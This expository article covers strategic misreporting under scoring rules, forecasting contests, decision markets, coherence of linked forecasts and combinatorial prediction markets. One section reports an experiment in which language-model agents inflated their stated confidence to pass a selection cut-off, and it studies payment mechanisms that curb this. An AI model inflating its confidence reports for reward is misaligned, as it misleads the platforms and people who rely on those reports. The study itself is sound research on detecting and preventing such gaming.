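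Lovén and Tarkoma call 0.7 the reserve report. Under any strictly proper rule, an agent at the break-even belief that gave this report would lose exactly the value of permission in expected score. The overseer doesn't need to know how common each belief is. Agents with beliefs between 0.4 and 0.7 all report 0.7, but only those above about 0.63 do at least as well as honesty in every outcome. If the action fails, an agent that believes 0.5 gets $0.60 in total, compared with $0.75 for honesty, so its exaggeration is profitable on average but not safe.

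The overseer could make reports easier to interpret by making the chance of approval an affine function of the report, meaning that its graph is a straight line. If she approves a report of q with probability q, an agent with b = 0.09 adds 0.045 to its belief, unless that would take it above 1. She can then subtract 0.045 to estimate the belief. But an agent that believes 0.2 is approved about a quarter of the time, and one that believes 0.6 is refused about a third of the time. To sort agents perfectly, she must never approve those with beliefs below 0.4 and always approve those with beliefs above it, which no straight line achieves. So whenever perfect sorting is possible, the best approval rule is not affine. Lovén and Tarkoma conclude that the overseer's own best choice creates the incentive to misreport.

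The probability of approval doesn't have to jump from zero to one at the reserve, however. In the example, it can rise in a straight line from zero at 0.55 to one at 0.7 and stay there, and the same agents will still win approval. With a gentler slope, some agents just above 0.4 would no longer be certain of approval. A slope that is only slightly too gentle causes little welfare loss, because the loss grows with the cube of the shortfall.

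The overseer can sort agents perfectly only if permission isn't worth too much to them. Under the quadratic rule, an agent that believes 0.4 loses 0.36 in expected score by reporting 1. If permission is worth more than that, some agents with lower beliefs will also report 1, and no cut-off excludes them. The overseer can deter them by approving only some reports of 1. For example, if permission is worth 0.72, approving half of those reports deters every agent below 0.4, but it also rejects half of the good actions.

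The scheme depends on an accurate estimate of what permission is worth. If the overseer thinks it is worth 0.09 but its true value is 0.16, agents that believe the probability of success is as low as 0.3 will report the cut-off of 0.7. The inflated reports also mislead anyone else who uses them, such as a doctor who relies on a triage score. In the model, every report gets a score, even if the overseer refuses the action and may never learn whether it would have succeeded.

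### Do language models exaggerate to pass a cut-off?

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that competed to be selected by a platform. For each of 200 web-search queries, six agents, built from two small Qwen models and a DeepSeek model, each proposed content and stated how likely it was to be relevant. The platform selected the two agents with the highest confidence. The researchers recorded each agent's initial confidence, described a payoff scheme and asked the agent to report its confidence again.

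When the payoff rewarded only selection, 95.8% of agents that started below the cut-off reported enough confidence to cross it. Adding a Brier score to the payoff reduced this to 51.6%. None crossed when the researchers asked again without describing any incentive, so the change wasn't just noise from repeating the question.

The researchers then gave the agents a tool that showed the expected payoff of every report they could make. With the Brier score, 75.3% now crossed the cut-off. In the earlier experiment with students, showing people their chances of winning led to more mistakes, but here the tool showed the agents a false report that did have a higher expected payoff than the honest one.

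Selection was worth 1, the same as the full range of the Brier score, so the prize was large compared with the score an agent expected to lose by lying. Given the other agents' reports, some lies were also safe, meaning that they left the agent no worse off in any outcome. The platform checked each agent with probability 0.3 and divided the score of each agent it checked by 0.3 to compensate. An agent that believed 0.5 and crossed the cut-off by reporting 0.7 could lose at most 0.8 in score, which is less than the prize. An agent that believed 0.2 and reported 0.7 could lose 1.5, so its lie was profitable on average but not safe.

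The simplest fix, proposed by Boutilier in 2011, is to subtract the value of selection from each selected agent's payment. Only the proper score then depends on the report, so honest reporting is optimal again. With this fix and the payoff tool, 2.1% of agents crossed the cut-off.

Zhou and colleagues add two further payments. A selected agent receives a reward if its content passes a relevance check, and pays a charge for the loss that its participation causes the other agents. The charge, calculated from the other agents' reports, is the most value they could have provided without the selected agent minus the value they provide in the actual selection. So an agent that displaces a better one loses more than it would under the Brier score alone. In theory, any misreport under the full mechanism lowers the agent's expected payoff, so misreporting is neither safe nor profitable. In the experiment,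 0.8% of agents crossed under the full mechanism, but it reproduced the selection implied by the initial reports for 85.5% of queries, compared with 92.5% for the simpler repair.

Zhou and colleagues also report a fall from 100% to 28% with a Brier score and to 0% with the full mechanism. These figures come from 50 artificial cases near the cut-off, in which a program, rather than a language model, chose the report by calculating which was most profitable. The 28% is also hard to reconcile with the payoffs in the main experiment, where an agent that close to the cut-off would lose at most about 0.002 by crossing it and gain 1, so every agent should cross.

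Both repairs require the platform to know what selection is worth to an agent. If the platform subtracts slightly too little, an agent close enough to the cut-off can again gain by lying. In calculations where the platform's figure was off by 5%, the full mechanism still selected correctly in 46.5% of cases, compared with about 15% for the simpler repair. The experiment also treats an agent's initial report as its true belief, which nobody can observe, and it doesn't allow agents to collude.

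### Forecasts of what each action would achieve

In a decision market, forecasters predict what would happen under each available action, and a decision maker uses the predictions to choose an action. She never sees the results of the actions she rejects, so she can score only the forecasts for the action she takes. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that a forecaster can then gain by misreporting even under a proper scoring rule.

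The problem arises even with a single expert. Suppose a company will choose whichever of two projects has the higher forecast, and the expert believes that A would succeed with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.1. If she reports this, the company chooses A, and her expected quadratic score is $0.76. If she instead claims that A has no chance, the company chooses B, so her false forecast for A is never tested. She can predict B more accurately, so her expected score rises to $0.91.

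This lie is profitable but not safe, because she gets only $0.19 if B succeeds. If she were certain that B would fail, she could report 0 for A and 0.01 for B and collect $0.9999 in the only outcome she considers possible, while honest reporting would pay at most $0.84.

The decision maker can restore the expert's incentive to be honest by sometimes choosing at random. Suppose she picks the favourite with probability 0.95 and the other project with probability 0.05, then divides the expert's score by the probability of the choice she made. In expectation, the expert then receives the full score for both forecasts, whichever project those forecasts make the favourite. Claiming that A has no chance now lowers the expert's expected score by 0.36. Chen, Kash, Ruberry and Shnayder proposed randomisation in a 2014 paper. Lovén and Tarkoma explain that honesty is strictly optimal only if every action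 has some chance of being selected.

The company therefore has to go ahead with the worse project 5% of the time, even when it knows that project is worse. It can do this less often only by raising the payment for the times it does. At 5% it multiplies the score by 20, and at 1% by 100.

Another approach, recommended by Othman and Sandholm and by Oesterheld and Conitzer in 2020, is to align the expert's payment with the decision maker's interests. The quadratic rule can be written as 2qx − q² plus a dollar if the project fails, where x is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The dollar is harmless when the expert can't affect the outcome, but here it rewards her for steering the company towards failure. Without the dollar, she earns p² on average for an honest forecast of a project with success probability p. She then expects 0.36 from A and only 0.01 from B, so she wants the company to choose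 A and reports 0.6 for it. She can still report any number below 0.6 for B. That misreport is safe in every outcome but gains her nothing, and the company learns only that B is the worse project.

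## Why do prizes for the best forecaster reward misreporting?

Most forecasting contests add up each contestant's scores over all the questions and give the prize to whoever has the highest total, rather than paying contestants their scores. The Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, picked its top 2% of "superforecasters" by total score, and Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, also ranks its entries by score. A contestant who wants the prize should maximise her chance of coming first, which can require a different report from the one that maximises her expected score.

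*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one event and two contestants. One contestant believes the event has probability 0.8, and her rival reports 0.9. If she reports 0.8, she gets the better score only if the event doesn't happen, so she gives herself a 20% chance of winning the prize. Reporting 0.95 instead lowers her expected quadratic score by 0.0225, but she then wins whenever the event happens, which raises her estimated chance of winning to 80%.

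This misreport is profitable but not safe. If the event doesn't happen, honesty would have won her the prize and the exaggeration loses it.

Exaggerating can be safe if an honest report has no chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) describes a contestant who correctly believes 0.5 while her two rivals report 0.1 and 0.9. One of the rivals always beats her honest report, but a report of 1 wins half the time. However, she needs to know what her rivals will report. If both reported 1, an honest report would win half the time, while copying them would win only a third of the time, because all three would tie whether or not the event happened.

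### Caring about both score and rank

In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) study a game between two forecasters in which each one's payoff combines a proper score with a bonus for outscoring the other. They find that a competitive forecaster should typically exaggerate her probability towards 0 or 1. They consider both her best response to an honest rival and the case where her rival is competitive too.

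Even a small bonus for the best score can make misreporting profitable. Suppose the forecaster who believes the probability is 0.8 receives her quadratic score in dollars and knows that her rival will report 0.9. Moving her report from 0.8 to just above 0.9 costs her one cent on average but raises her chance of the bonus by 60 percentage points. She gains on average if the bonus is more than 1.7 cents.

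Contestants do misreport in practice. Andrew Landgraf, who won Kaggle's 2017 contest to predict the results of a college basketball tournament, told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, and then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. Witkowski and colleagues point out that this harms the organiser in two ways, because contestants submit distorted forecasts and spend time on strategy that they could have spent on forecasting. However, they also cite a 2013 result by Lichtendahl and colleagues that, in one common model, the simple average of such strategic forecasts is more accurate than that of honest ones.

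### Drawing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that honesty can't be strictly best in any contest that picks its winner without chance. If the other reports are fixed, a contestant's report determines only the set of outcomes in which she wins. There are finitely many such sets but infinitely many possible reports, so some misreports must do exactly as well as honesty.

Their solution for a single event is a lottery called ELF, short for Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism. Each of the n contestants starts with an equal chance of winning, 1/n. Once the outcome x is known, the organiser changes contestant i's chance to

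1/n + (1/n) × [s(qᵢ, x) − the average score of the others]

and draws the winner. The scores come from a strictly proper rule and lie between 0 and 1, so nobody's chance is negative, and the chances add up to 1. The bracket is the payment under Kilgour and Gerchak's competitive scoring rule. A contestant's report affects only her own score, so she maximises her chance of winning by maximising her expected score, which means reporting honestly. (Smaller coalitions can still raise their joint chance by reporting an average.)

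In the first example, ELF gives the contestant who believes 0.8 an expected 50.5% chance of winning if she reports honestly and 49.4% if she reports 0.95. But the rule does little to favour good forecasters. In a contest of n people, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster has at most a 2% chance against 99 others.

For contests with many events, Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose I-ELF, which works in two steps:

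1. The organiser holds a separate ELF lottery for each event and gives the winner one point.
2. The contestant with the most points wins the prize, and the organiser breaks ties at random.

A higher expected score on any event raises a contestant's chance of getting that event's point, and an extra point can only help her win. Honesty is therefore strictly best if all scores are below 1 and she believes the events are independent, meaning that learning about one would not change her beliefs about the others. If she believes they are linked, a point may be worth more to her when a particular outcome occurs, and she may want to overstate the probability of that outcome.

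### How many events does an honest contest need?

As the number of independent events grows, the probability that I-ELF picks the most accurate forecaster approaches 1. Frongillo and colleagues measure a forecaster's inaccuracy by the average squared distance between her beliefs and the true probabilities, and ask how many events a contest needs to pick someone within ε of the best. They show that I-ELF needs at most order n log n events, improving on the earlier bound of order n² log n.

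They also show that I-ELF can't do much better than this. Suppose one contestant is always right and everyone else is always wrong. The good forecaster wins each point with probability 2/n, and each of the others with probability slightly below 1/n. With too few events, one of the many bad forecasters will probably collect more points than the good one by luck.

To reduce the number further, Frongillo and colleagues give up exact honesty. They use online-learning algorithms, which computer scientists developed to decide which of several experts to follow. One of them, multiplicative weights, gives each contestant a chance of winning proportional to

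e^(η × total score)

where η is a small positive number. Because η is small, one event can change her chance only slightly, and the change is almost proportional to the change in her score. Her best report is then close to her belief. Frongillo and colleagues prove that if any of her reports is more than 4η from her belief, she has another set of reports that gives her a higher chance of winning, whatever the others do.

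If ε is 0.1, they set η to 0.0025, so contestants have no reason to move any report by more than one percentage point. The remaining misreports aren't safe in every outcome either. Under a strictly proper rule, any misreport gives a contestant a lower total than honest reporting would in at least one outcome she thinks possible, and a lower total always reduces her chance of winning.

The table shows how many events are enough, according to their formulas, for a 95% chance of picking someone within 0.1 of the best.

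| Rule | 100 contestants | 1,000 contestants |
|---|---|---|
| I-ELF, original analysis | 17.6 million | 2.3 billion |
| I-ELF, Frongillo and colleagues' analysis | 444,000 | 5.6 million |
| Multiplicative weights | 166,000 | 212,000 |
| Highest total score, if everyone is honest | 1,500 | 2,000 |

These guarantees cover the worst case, so a real contest may need fewer events. But a margin of 0.1 is generous, since a forecaster who is 30 percentage points off on every event still scores within 0.1 of a perfect one. Landgraf's contest had 442 entrants and the equivalent of 2,278 yes/no events, which is far fewer events than the guarantees for the honest and nearly honest rules require. For multiplicative weights and the highest-score rule with honest contestants, the number of events required grows only with the logarithm of n. Frongillo and colleagues prove that no rule can improve on this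 growth, even if the organiser knows everyone's true beliefs.

### Do many events make honesty best?

Organisers still mostly use the highest-score rule, perhaps because they expect the incentive to misreport to fade as the number of events grows. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) calls this belief folklore, quoting Aldous's 2019 remark that "in the long run it is best to be 'honest,'" and shows that the belief isn't true in general.

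In their counterexample, each event independently has probability p or 1 − p, where p is below one half. One contestant knows which, and the others know only that the two are equally likely, so they believe one half. To simplify the calculation, we can relabel the events so that each has probability p. Suppose the uninformed contestants all report one half and the informed one reports r, below one half, for every event. Comparing the total quadratic scores shows that she wins if the fraction of events that happen is below

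(1/2 + r)/2

Moving r towards one half raises this limit. With p = 0.2 and ten events, she wins with an honest report if at most three events happen, which has a probability of 88%. If she reports 0.35, she also wins when four happen, which raises her chance to 97%. She accepts a lower expected score to make her score less variable, like a sports team that plays cautiously to protect a lead.

Monroe and colleagues call this hedging. Unlike the exaggeration in the first example, this hedge is safe in every outcome if the others report one half, because it wins whenever an honest report would.

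Their main theorem allows the other contestants to be slightly dishonest. If everyone's reports are close enough to their beliefs, the informed contestant does at least as well in every outcome, and better in some, by reporting halfway between p and one half. So it can't be an equilibrium for everyone to be nearly honest, because at least one contestant would want to change her reports. This holds for any number of events.

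For p = 0.1, the theorem rules out equilibria in which everyone's reports stay within a certain root-mean-square distance of their beliefs. This distance approaches about 0.042 as the number of events grows. Monroe and colleagues say that 32 events are enough to rule out a distance of 0.04, but their stated condition requires about 1.3 million. With any number of events, the hedge does at least as well as any such nearly honest report. The condition is used only to prove that the hedge sometimes does strictly better.

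The counterexample shows that the best report can stay far from the truth as the number of events grows, but the gain from hedging still shrinks. With p = 0.2 and 100 events, the informed contestant would win more than 99.9% of the time by reporting honestly, so hedging could add less than a tenth of a percentage point to that chance. A contestant who would rather not strategize may reasonably ignore so small a gain.

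Nobody knows the equilibrium of this game for more than two events. With one event and two contestants, the informed contestant claims to be certain of the more likely outcome, and the other reports 0 or 1 at random. If p = 0.3, the informed contestant wins 60% of the time, compared with 70% if both were honest. With two events and p = 0.4, she never reports her actual belief. She reports one half for both events 37.5% of the time, and otherwise claims certainty about one and reports one half for the other.

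Monroe and colleagues also show that two contestants report almost honestly if both think they have a realistic chance of winning, roughly between 20% and 80%, and are unsure enough of each other's reports. The difference between their total scores then approximately follows a bell curve. Near the middle of that curve, a contestant's chance of winning rises almost in proportion to her score on any one event, so she does best by nearly maximising her expected score. The bound on her misreports shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the number of events, so halving it takes about 16 times as many events. But more events also reveal differences in skill, so a weaker contestant may eventually have no realistic chance of winning.

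With more than two contestants, each must beat the best of the others, which again favours exaggeration. Monroe and colleagues expect this effect to outweigh the incentive for honesty among closely matched leaders, but they haven't proved it. They also conjecture that the highest-score rule usually picks one of the best forecasters even when many contestants misreport.

### Forecasting platforms in 2021

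Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, examined the incentives on Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell at the time. To study tournaments that reward only the top few places, they simulated a perfect forecaster competing against 30 others on five questions with numerical answers. Honest forecasts put her in the top three 13.5% of the time. Distorting one forecast raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. With about ten questions or more, distorting a single forecast helped much less.

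Sempere and Lawsen also found that Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell used an improper version of the Brier score. The platforms averaged a forecaster's daily penalties over the time a question was open, so each day counted for more if the question closed early. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks, and otherwise the question closes as a "no" after a year. The best report for the first two weeks is 74%. This improves the forecaster's expected score but is not safe, because the forecaster scores worse than with an honest report if the event doesn't happen. The remedy is to base each day's weight on the question's planned length. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the problem and that its in-house platform for superforecasters used a proper rule.

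A forecaster could also safely improve her average score by skipping questions. Suppose the penalty is the squared error and her average so far is 0.04. If she believes an event has probability 0.5, an honest forecast adds a penalty of 0.25 whatever happens, so she is certain to have a better average if she skips the question. The same is true for any belief between 0.2 and 0.8. Sempere and Lawsen suggest requiring forecasts on every question, or treating a missing forecast as if it matched the community's.

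### How hard is it to find the best entry?

With one event and known rival reports, a contestant can find her best report almost immediately. She wins if the event happens and her report is the highest, or if it doesn't happen and her report is the lowest. If she thinks the event is more likely than not, she should report a probability just above the highest rival's, and otherwise just below the lowest.

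With m events there are 2ᵐ possible outcomes, and even computing a forecaster's exact chance of winning with a given entry is #P-hard in general. Suppose she reports rₜ for event t and her only rival reports sₜ. She wins if the sum of 2(rₜ − sₜ) over the events that happen exceeds the sum of rₜ² − sₜ² over all events. If every event has probability one half, her chance of winning is the fraction of all subsets of the numbers 2(rₜ − sₜ) whose sum exceeds this threshold. Counting such subsets is a standard #P-hard problem, and suitable reports can reproduce any instance of it.

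This gives an organiser little protection, since the contestant can estimate her chance of winning to within about one percentage point by simulating 10,000 contests. If the contest accepts only whole percentages, she can compute her chance against one rival exactly in polynomial time, because the difference between their total scores can take only a limited number of values.

These results concern evaluating a given entry. Monroe and colleagues don't prove that finding the best entry is hard, and the #P-hardness of exact evaluation doesn't imply it, since a contestant may be able to recognise a better entry without knowing her exact chance of winning. Landgraf won in 2017 with a search that relied on estimates of both the games and the other entries.

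## How hard is it to find a riskless gain across logically linked questions?

If a forecaster's probabilities for several linked questions contradict one another, she can make them consistent in a way that scores better whatever happens. Suppose she says 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain, and the principal adds up her Brier losses on the two statements. One statement will be true and the other false, so her squared errors are 0.16 and 0.36, a total of 0.52 whether or not it rains. If she says 0.5 for both, her total loss is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50.

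She gains in the same way that a coalition gains by averaging. Under the quadratic rule, a report of 0.6 for no rain scores the same as a report of 0.4 for rain, so she earns what two forecasters who believe 0.6 and 0.4 for rain would earn together. Like them, she does better by reporting the average, 0.5, on both questions, and she gains 2 × 0.1² = 0.02.

Anyone can spot a contradiction between two statements. A contradiction spread across hundreds of statements can be extremely hard to find.

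### Every incoherent forecast loses to a coherent one

De Finetti studied this effect for the quadratic rule in 1974. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved a general version. It covers any finite list of events and any strictly proper rule whose payments change continuously with the report, with the scores added up over the list. A forecast is coherent if at least one probability distribution over the possible worlds gives every event its stated probability. The theorem has two parts:

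- If a forecast is coherent, every other forecast does worse than it in at least one world.
- If a forecast is incoherent, some coherent forecast does better than it in every world.

The first part follows from the averaging argument for a lone forecaster. The second has a geometric proof, which is easiest to see with two events. Suppose a forecaster gives a team a 0.95 chance of winning the final but a 0.55 chance of reaching it. We can write each possible outcome as a point (wins, reaches), with 1 for true and 0 for false. The team can win the final (1, 1), reach it and lose (0, 1), or fail to reach it (0, 0). The coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of these three points, which fill the triangle between them.

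The forecast (0.95, 0.55) lies outside the triangle, and the nearest point inside is (0.75, 0.75). Moving the forecast to that point brings it closer to all three corners. The total Brier loss in each world is the squared distance from the forecast to that world's corner, so the move lowers the loss in every world.

| World | Loss from 0.95 and 0.55 | Loss from 0.75 and 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| The team wins the final | 0.205 | 0.125 |
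| The team reaches the final and loses | 1.105 | 0.625 |
| The team does not reach the final | 1.205 | 1.125 |

She saves at least 0.08 in every world, which is the squared distance she moved, 0.2² + 0.2². Moving to the nearest point of the triangle always saves at least the squared distance moved, because the triangle is convex. At that point, the line back to the old forecast makes an angle of at least 90 degrees with the line to any corner. By Pythagoras, the old squared distance to the corner is therefore at least the new one plus the squared distance moved.

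No other report guarantees her more, for the same reason that no other joint misreport guarantees a coalition more. For other strictly proper rules, the Bregman divergence described in the earlier section on averaging replaces squared distance.

If the scoring rule is proper but not strictly proper, an incoherent forecaster can still find a coherent forecast that never does worse, but it may not do better. For example, every forecast earns the same amount under a rule with constant payments. Predd and colleagues left open whether the theorem also holds for rules whose payments are discontinuous in the forecast.

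An incoherent forecast is not always beaten in every outcome by some coherent one, as the rule with a kink at one half from the earlier section shows. Suppose a forecaster says 0.6 for rain and 0.5 for no rain. Her total score under that rule is 0.59 if it rains and −0.61 if it stays dry. No coherent forecast beats hers in both outcomes. One that favours rain scores more than 1 if it rains but less than −1 if it stays dry, one that favours dry weather does the reverse, and one with even odds scores 0 either way.

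*Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (Pruss, 2021) identifies exactly which rules guarantee that, for every incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast scores better in every world. When all scores are finite, the guarantee fails only if the scores of coherent forecasts leave a gap like the one above and an incoherent forecast's score can fall into it. Some discontinuous rules leave no such gap, so the guarantee holds for them too. The result also covers rules that score a whole forecast at once instead of adding up scores for each event.

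### Is this a misreport or a correction?

If honesty means reporting what one believes, a forecaster who believes 0.6 and 0.6 but reports 0.5 and 0.5 is misreporting, and doing so is profitable and safe in every outcome. The proof that a lone forecaster cannot do this doesn't apply here because it assumes her beliefs are coherent.

Pruss notes that philosophers who study belief have instead used such theorems to argue that reasonable forecasts are always coherent. On this view, a forecaster who notices the contradiction should change her mind, and her new report is then honest.

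However, the safe correction isn't always the sensible one. Suppose she thought hard about the chance of rain but answered the question about no rain carelessly. She should then keep 0.6 for rain and report 0.4 for no rain. This change lowers her loss from 0.52 to 0.32 if it rains but raises it to 0.72 if it stays dry, so it isn't safe.

The best safe correction also depends on the scoring rule. If she says 1% for rain and 50% for no rain, she gets the largest guaranteed gain by changing the chance of rain to 25.5% under the quadratic rule and to about 9% under the logarithmic rule, even though her evidence about the weather is the same.

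The principal can make the correction herself, because it depends only on the reports and the logical links between the events. She then faces the same computation as the forecaster.

### Checking for contradictions

Checking the forecasts two at a time can miss an inconsistency. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal will each vote yes or no, and a forecaster gives each pair an 80% chance of voting differently. Any two of these forecasts are compatible. But at most two of the three pairs can vote differently, so the three probabilities cannot add up to more than 2, and hers add up to 2.4. If she reported two thirds for each pair, she would cut her total Brier loss by at least 0.053 however the three vote.

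The general problem, called probabilistic satisfiability, is to decide whether any distribution over possible worlds gives each logical statement in a list its stated probability. A possible world is an assignment of true or false to every basic proposition, so 100 propositions allow about 10³⁰ worlds.

The problem is NP-hard because it contains ordinary satisfiability as a special case. As *A Geometric Presentation of Probabilistic Satisfiability* (2010) explains, if every stated probability is 1, the forecast is coherent exactly when all the statements can be true together.

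A coherent forecast nevertheless has a short proof that it is coherent. The proof is a list of worlds with a weight for each. A computer can check it by confirming that the weights are not negative and add up to 1, and that, for each statement, the weights of the worlds where it is true add up to its stated probability. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) credits Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou with showing in 1988 that a proof for k statements never needs more than k + 1 worlds. This follows from Carathéodory's theorem that any weighted average of points in k dimensions is also a weighted average of at most k + 1 of them. The proof for a forecast on 100 statements therefore needs at most 101 of the 10³⁰ worlds.

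The weights must also be short enough to write down. A lemma in *Causal Modeling with Probabilistic Simulation Models* (2018) guarantees this by bounding the number of digits needed to write the solution of such a system of equations. Probabilistic satisfiability is therefore in NP. It is also NP-hard, so it is NP-complete.

The problem remains NP-hard even if every statement has the form "X or Y", where X and Y are basic propositions or their negations. This is perhaps surprising, because a computer can quickly decide whether such statements can all be true at once. *A Polynomial-time Fragment of Epistemic Probabilistic Argumentation (Technical Report)* (2018) uses the hardness result in one of its proofs.

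Under any scoring rule that meets the dominance theorem's conditions, some other report does better in every world exactly when the stated probabilities are incoherent. Deciding whether probabilities are coherent is NP-complete, so deciding whether a dominating report exists is coNP-complete. When no such report exists, the list of weighted worlds is a short proof of that.

Checking that one report dominates another may require comparing their losses in every world, so a dominating report is not a short proof that a riskless gain exists. Suppose a forecaster has given a probability of 0.5 to one long and complicated statement, and a friend advises her to report 0 instead. The advice is safe if the statement contradicts itself, but if the statement is true in even one world, her loss there rises from 0.25 to 1. She therefore has to solve a satisfiability problem to know whether the advice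 is safe.

These results concern the worst case. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* describes a method called column generation that, in practice, can avoid listing all the worlds. The program starts with a small set of candidate worlds, finds the weights that come closest to satisfying the requirements, and searches for another possible world that would improve the fit. It repeats this until the weights match the stated probabilities or no other world would improve the fit. Finding the next world is itself a hard problem, but satisfiability solvers often handle large instances quickly.

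### When the answer is easy

If the principal lists all the possible worlds, the forecaster can use linear programming to check coherence in polynomial time, and she can also find the nearest coherent forecast efficiently. The computation is hard only when a short description stands for an enormous number of worlds.

Some common sets of questions are easy even without a list. If the events have no logical links, any probabilities are coherent. If exactly one of several candidates will win, their probabilities must add up to 1. When they add up to more, the forecaster finds the best safe correction under the quadratic rule by subtracting the same amount from each, stopping at zero. For instance, probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 each fall by about 0.067.

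A riskless gain is also easy to find across questions with successive deadlines. A minister who resigns by June has also resigned by July, so the probability must not fall as the deadline gets later. If a forecaster says 0.5 for June, 0.4 for July and 0.6 for August, she can replace the first two with their average, 0.45.

### Pricing linked bets

A combinatorial prediction market lets people bet on logical combinations of events, such as a Democrat winning Ohio and Florida but not Texas. If the operator's prices are incoherent, a trader can collect the amount that an incoherent forecaster could have saved. In the voting example, suppose the market pays 80 cents for each of the three bets that a pair will disagree. A trader who sells one of each receives $2.40 and later pays out at most $2, for a riskless profit of at least 40 cents.

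Hanson's logarithmic market maker, an automated trader that many prediction markets use, prevents this by calculating every price from a single distribution over the worlds. It is a market scoring rule, so each trader moves a shared forecast and is paid the change in its score. For every world ω, the market maker keeps track of q_ω, the number of shares sold that will pay a dollar in that world. The cost function is

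C(q) = b ln Σ e^(q_ω/b)

where the sum runs over all worlds and b determines how slowly prices move. A trader whose purchase changes the quantities from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q). The price of a share in one world is e^(q_ω/b) divided by the sum, and the price of a bet is the total price of the worlds in which it pays.

Suppose the only question is whether it will rain, b is 100 and nobody has traded. The price of rain is 50 cents. A trader who buys 50 shares of rain pays 100 ln[(e^0.5 + 1)/2] = $28.09 and raises the price to about 62 cents. If it rains, she gains $21.91, which is 100 times the increase in the logarithmic score when the forecast moves from 0.5 to 0.62.

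The operator's loss cannot exceed b ln N, where N is the number of worlds. This limit is affordable even for a large market, since with 50 yes/no events it is only 50 times as high as with one. But with 50 events, the sum in the cost function has about 10¹⁵ terms, one for each world.

Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008), in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers*, show that no shortcut is likely to exist. Computing the prices is #P-hard even if the market accepts only one of these kinds of bet:

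- A given horse finishes in a given position.
- One horse beats another.
- At least one of two events happens.
- Two events both happen.

Their proofs use the market to count the worlds that satisfy a list of statements. Suppose there are N yes/no events and k statements of the form "X or Y", and traders buy b ln 2ᴺ shares of each statement. Each purchase multiplies the term e^(q_ω/b) by 2ᴺ for every world ω in which that statement is true, so a world that satisfies the whole list contributes 2^(kN) to the sum in the cost function. If at least one world satisfies the list, the worlds that fail it contribute less than 2^(kN) in total. Dividing the sum by 2^(kN) and rounding down then gives the number of worlds that satisfy the list, and counting these is #P-hard.

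For example, suppose the events are A and B, and the statements are "A or B" and "(not A) or B". Both statements are true in the two worlds where B happens, which contribute 16 each. The other two worlds contribute 4 each, so the sum is 40, and 40/16 rounds down to 2.

Matching willing bettors with each other can be easier than quoting prices. For bets on the position of a single horse, an auctioneer can find acceptable trades in polynomial time, even though computing the market maker's prices is #P-hard. Some restricted bets are easy to price, however. Chen, Goel and Pennock found a polynomial-time method for pricing bets on how far a team will advance in a knockout tournament.

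### Approximate prices

The difficulty of pricing is a bigger problem for the operator than for the traders, because she must rule out every contradiction while a trader needs to find only one. Operators often avoid the problem by pricing related bets separately. Chen and colleagues point out that at a racetrack, money placed on a horse to win doesn't directly change its odds of finishing in the top two, though logically it should.

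An operator can also approximate the exact prices, but Chen, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) warn in the workshop report *Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing* that traders may exploit the errors and cause the market maker "a large or even infinite loss". Pricing a share at 51 cents instead of 50 may do little harm by itself, but losses can grow when related prices are inconsistent and a trader can repeat the same riskless trade.

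But prices can be coherent without being the exact logarithmic ones. The approximate market maker that Chen and colleagues propose for horse races keeps a table with the price of each horse in each position. After a purchase, it raises the prices of the shares bought, then repeatedly rescales the rows and columns until each adds up to 1. Any such table is a weighted average of complete race results, so the prices are coherent apart from rounding. With two horses, a purchase that would move the exact price from 50 to 67 cents moves the approximate price to only 59 cents. The operator's worst-case loss remains limited.

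Another approach, called constraint generation, starts with separate markets that are easy to price. The operator then looks for logical relationships that the prices violate and makes the riskless trades herself, which corrects the prices. Dudík and colleagues developed a practical market maker of this type, and the PredictWise election market used it. Such a system removes only the contradictions it checks for. If it compared only two bets on pairs of voters at a time, it would miss the contradiction involving Ann, Ben and Cal.

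Integer programming, a general method for optimising over whole-number choices, can search more widely. It can find the world in which a given set of trades pays least. If the trades still make money there, they are riskless. Kroer and colleagues applied integer programming to combinatorial markets in 2016. The search can take exponential time in the worst case, but modern solvers often finish much sooner.

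### Riskless trades on Polymarket

Traders on Polymarket, a large prediction market, buy and sell YES and NO shares that each pay a dollar if they turn out to be right. Questions about the same event have separate order books, so their prices can be inconsistent. If YES shares in the only three candidates in an election cost 40, 35 and 22 cents, a trader can buy one of each for 97 cents and be sure of a dollar.

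Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* that traders made about $40 million from contradictory prices in markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025. About $10.6 million came from YES and NO shares in a single question, and $29 million from questions with several possible answers. They found only about $95,000 in profits from logically linked pairs of markets, such as one on who would win the presidential election and another on the margin of victory.

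Finding the linked pairs was difficult. Comparing two markets with n and m possible answers can require on the order of 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ checks, so Saguillo and colleagues compared only markets on the same topic with the same closing date and reduced each to at most five answers. They then asked a language model which combinations of answers were possible. For markets that closed on the day of the 2024 US election, the model classified 1,576 of 46,360 pairs as linked. An automatic check cut these to 374, and human reviewers kept 13. The profit from linked pairs may therefore be small partly because few pairs met the strict definition. These markets also had little money available to trade.

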